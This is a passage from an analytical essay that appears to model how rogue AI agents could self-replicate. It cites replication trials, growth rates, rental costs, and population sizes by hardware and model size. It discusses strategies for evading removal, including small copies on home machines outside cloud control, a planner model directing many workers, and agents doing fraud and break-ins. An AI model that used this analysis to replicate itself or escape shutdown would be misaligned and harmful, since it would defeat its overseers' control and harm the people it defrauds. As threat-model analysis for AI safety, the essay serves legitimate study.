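In the trials by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy of itself in 33 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, and each step in a chain of copies took about 54 minutes. At that pace, an agent could make almost 27 attempts a day, which would produce about nine copies. If every copy replicated at the same rate, one agent would become more than 90,000 in five days, and by the eighth day the copies would outnumber all the data-center processors Nvidia shipped in four years.

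The experiment measured only part of what determines growth. For attempts on machines outside a laboratory, the calculation is closer to:

copies per day = attempts per day × chance that the target is suitable × success rate on a suitable target

The researchers gave every agent the address of a machine with a known weakness and a large enough graphics processor, so the middle term was 1. If it were one in a thousand, an agent would make 0.009 copies a day, and the population would shrink unless the average copy lasted at least 16 weeks. The laboratory test also had no owners switching off machines or companies removing intruders.

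The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess, and it may lower the estimate too much. An agent that recognizes an unsuitable machine within seconds could check thousands a day instead of spending 54 minutes on each. Computing power would hardly limit it either. Air and colleagues estimate that renting an A100 to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so if one run in three succeeds, a working copy costs about $3 to $5. The number of reachable machines with large graphics cards probably matters far more than the cost of trying, and no published experiment has measured that number for these agents.

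### Many small models or a few large ones

On a fixed budget, a population that ran a more capable model would usually have fewer agents. The table compares what a population could run for about $2,700 an hour, the cost of renting 1,000 H100s. The estimates assume that each agent has 92,000 tokens of context and that Mistral Large 4 needs as much cache per agent as Qwen3.8-27B.

| Hardware | Agents on Qwen3.8-27B | Agents on a larger model |
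|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 8,000 | 625 (Mistral Large 4) |
| 36 servers with eight B200s each | about 7,700 | about 5,400 (Mistral Large 4) |
| 31 servers with eight B300s each | about 10,600 | 1,240 to 9,300 (Kimi K3) |

On H100s, choosing the larger model reduces the population by a factor of 13, because its weights fill nearly the whole server. On newer servers, the weights leave plenty of room for caches, and the population can fall by less than a third. Rogue agents that could rent B200s would therefore have little reason to prefer the small model. The range for Kimi K3 depends on whether every card must hold its own copy of the cache.

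Home machines don't allow this choice because a gaming card can't hold either of the larger models, and splitting one of those models across many PCs makes it slow and easy to interrupt.

A population of rogue agents is harder to remove completely if it runs on small models. Each copy works alone, can be copied as a file of 10 to 16 GB and can run on a machine that no cloud company controls. Large models need servers that few sellers offer, so investigators have fewer places to look. In a reply to a reader, Ånestrand argued that the most capable model the rogue agents use in the scenario is too large for their population to exceed a few million.

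Large models are the greater concern for difficult work. Earning money month after month, deceiving fraud investigators and keeping servers running all require the reliability that METR found lacking. Running more copies of a weak model sometimes makes up for this, but not always. If a small model has a 5 percent chance of completing a hard task and a large one has a 40 percent chance, thirteen independent attempts by small agents would succeed at least once 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^13), compared with 40 percent for one attempt by the large model on the same H100s.

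But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different Qwen models often did in the vulnerability study by García-Carrasco and colleagues. Repeated attempts also help only if the agents can tell which one worked and if failures have minor consequences. A failed fraudulent email has almost no consequences, so having many agents is an advantage in email fraud. A failed break-in at a well-defended company may alert the people who watch its network, so thirteen clumsy attempts could be worse for the agents than one competent attempt.

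The two kinds of agent could also work together. In Anthropic's spreading test, one model directed the copying of another. A population of agents could likewise rent just one expensive server for a large model that plans and checks, while thousands of small agents do routine work on home machines. If the population lost that server, the small agents would have no planner until they found another server.
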